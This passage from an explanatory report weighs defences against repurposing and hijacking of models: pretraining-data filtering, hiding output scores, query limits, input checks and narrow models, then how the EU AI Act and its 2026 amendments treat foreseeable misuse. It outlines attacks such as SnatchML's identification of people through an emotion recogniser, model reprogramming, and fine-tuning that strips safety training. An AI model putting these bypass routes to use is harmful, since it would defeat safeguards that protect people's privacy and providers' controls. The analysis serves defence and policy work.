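The developer also has to name the restricted tasks in advance and collect examples of them. SOPHON simulates only attackers who change the weights, so it doesn't train the model against those who leave the weights unchanged and use an input program or stored references instead. After release, attackers can keep trying new methods on their own copies, which the developer can no longer update.

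### Never teaching the ability

Suppressing an ability may leave most of what it needs in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead proposes filtering a language model's pretraining data, the large body of text from which it first learns, to build safeguards that resist tampering even when anyone can download the weights.

A suppressed ability should be easier for an attacker to restore than one the model never learned. Undoing the suppression can be as quick as the brief fine-tuning that Panfilov and colleagues used to remove safety training. If the developer left the relevant texts out of the training data, the attacker has to find them and train the model on them.

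Filtering the training data should work best against tasks that depend on particular facts, since a network can't recall facts that weren't in its training data. But an attacker who has the facts can put them in the prompt, and a capable model may be able to use them.

Skills are harder to leave out, especially when the original task needs them. Developers can leave names out of an emotion recogniser's training data, but they still have to include faces. Even removing all the data wouldn't be enough, since SnatchML could identify people using an untrained network with random weights.

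Filtering also requires the developer to decide what to exclude before the most expensive stage of training begins. If the filter misses something, the developer may have to repeat that stage or rely on suppression instead. If it removes too much, the model may lack useful knowledge of related subjects.

### Limits at the service

A provider that keeps the weights to itself has other options, because every attacker has to go through its service.

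| Measure | What it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Returning only the winning label | Matching scores to references; reading scores through a private layer | Input programs with a lookup table; hijacking through training data |
| Limiting queries | Searching for an input program by trial and error | Programs found on a copy of the model; matching against a few references |
| Checking inputs | Conspicuous frames and meaningless strings of words | Disguised programs; new uses of ordinary inputs |
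| Using a narrow model | Requests that need abilities the model never learned | Reprogramming; information left over in the outputs |

Hiding the scores is the most direct defence against SnatchML. If an emotion recogniser returns only one of seven labels, a single answer can't separate more than seven people. An attacker could combine the answers to several altered copies of a picture, but Salem and colleagues had little success when they used extra queries to get around a shortage of labels. Hiding the scores also keeps them from honest customers, such as a doctor who wants to know how certain a diagnosis is. It doesn't prevent all repurposing either, since Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed text classifiers using only the labels.

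Query limits slow reprogramming much more than they slow SnatchML. Tsai and colleagues needed 23,800 queries to reprogram Clarifai's moderation model, so a limit of 1,000 a day would have delayed them by more than three weeks, unless they had opened several accounts. SnatchML needs only one query for each stored reference and one for each new picture, so someone looking for 40 people could store a reference for each in the first few minutes.

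Input checks could catch the patterned frames used in 2018, though perhaps not the disguised versions. Adversarial training barely hindered the attack by Elsayed and colleagues. No check on the pictures can detect SnatchML, because the attacker sends exactly the kind of pictures the service expects.

The phone company with the billing chatbot would probably gain most from a narrower model. If the model could only select from a list of prepared answers about bills, no wording would get it to write a computer program, but it couldn't help a customer whose problem the list doesn't cover. Using a second model to check whether each question is about billing would allow more flexible answers, but customers could try to phrase other requests so that they pass the check.

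A narrow model can still be unsafe. The emotion recogniser, for example, revealed people's identities. Narrow training may make reprogramming harder, as it seemed to for the AlexNet trained on digits, but an attacker with a better search might still succeed.

### Does the law assume that a model has only one use?

Ghorbel and colleagues argue that their attack undermines laws that judge a model by its purpose, such as the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. They write that the Act grades risk by the task a model was trained for, and so assumes that a model trained for one task is unlikely to learn another. Their experiments are good evidence against that assumption, but the Act doesn't depend on it.

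Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the changes that the EU made in July 2026. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, according to the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents, so the definition depends on what the provider has told people rather than on what the network has learned. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, which implies that a model can have more than one use.

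The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including many used in areas such as biometrics and law enforcement. Their providers must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse and warn customers about them. They must also make the systems resilient against outsiders who try to "alter their use" by exploiting vulnerabilities, which is close to describing hijacking. The Act mentions poisoned training data and tampered components.

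If a customer gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk, the customer takes over the provider's legal duties. The original provider normally has to supply documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

In Ghorbel and colleagues' example, a camera operator buys an emotion recogniser and uses it to track a minority. Under these rules, the operator couldn't avoid responsibility by pointing to the vendor's compliance. The Act prohibits using biometric systems to infer individuals' race, with an exception for some law-enforcement work. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

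The operator might still escape detection. An inspector would have to search the software that receives the model's outputs for stored references to particular people. This enforcement problem would exist even if the law ignored purposes.

Ghorbel and colleagues' criticism applies more strongly to systems outside the high-risk category. The high-risk rules don't require a company that sells a harmless image classifier to find out whether someone could use it to identify faces. But a rule based on everything a model could do would cover far too many systems. Random-weight networks and programs that compare raw pixels can both identify faces in some collections, so almost any image software might count as a face identifier.

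The 2026 amendments take capability into account for a much narrower set of harms. They ban systems whose intended purpose is to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also ban systems whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

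The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and restricting its use. A provider may therefore combine several approaches that researchers have tested separately. The preamble also states that the ban shouldn't stop developers from building the general ability to generate images. The ban clearly covers a typed request that gets past the safeguards, but it is less clear whether fine-tuning or a specially trained input program would count as a significant technical modification.

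Even the intended purpose of a general-purpose system may depend partly on its capabilities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, especially where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's marketing promoted them. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. Public consultation on the draft ran until July 23, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*.

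Many of these duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2026 as the start of the new bans on sexual images. The rules for most high-risk systems begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, begin on August 2, 2028. Until the relevant date, the Act doesn't require providers to make these systems resist attempts to alter their use.
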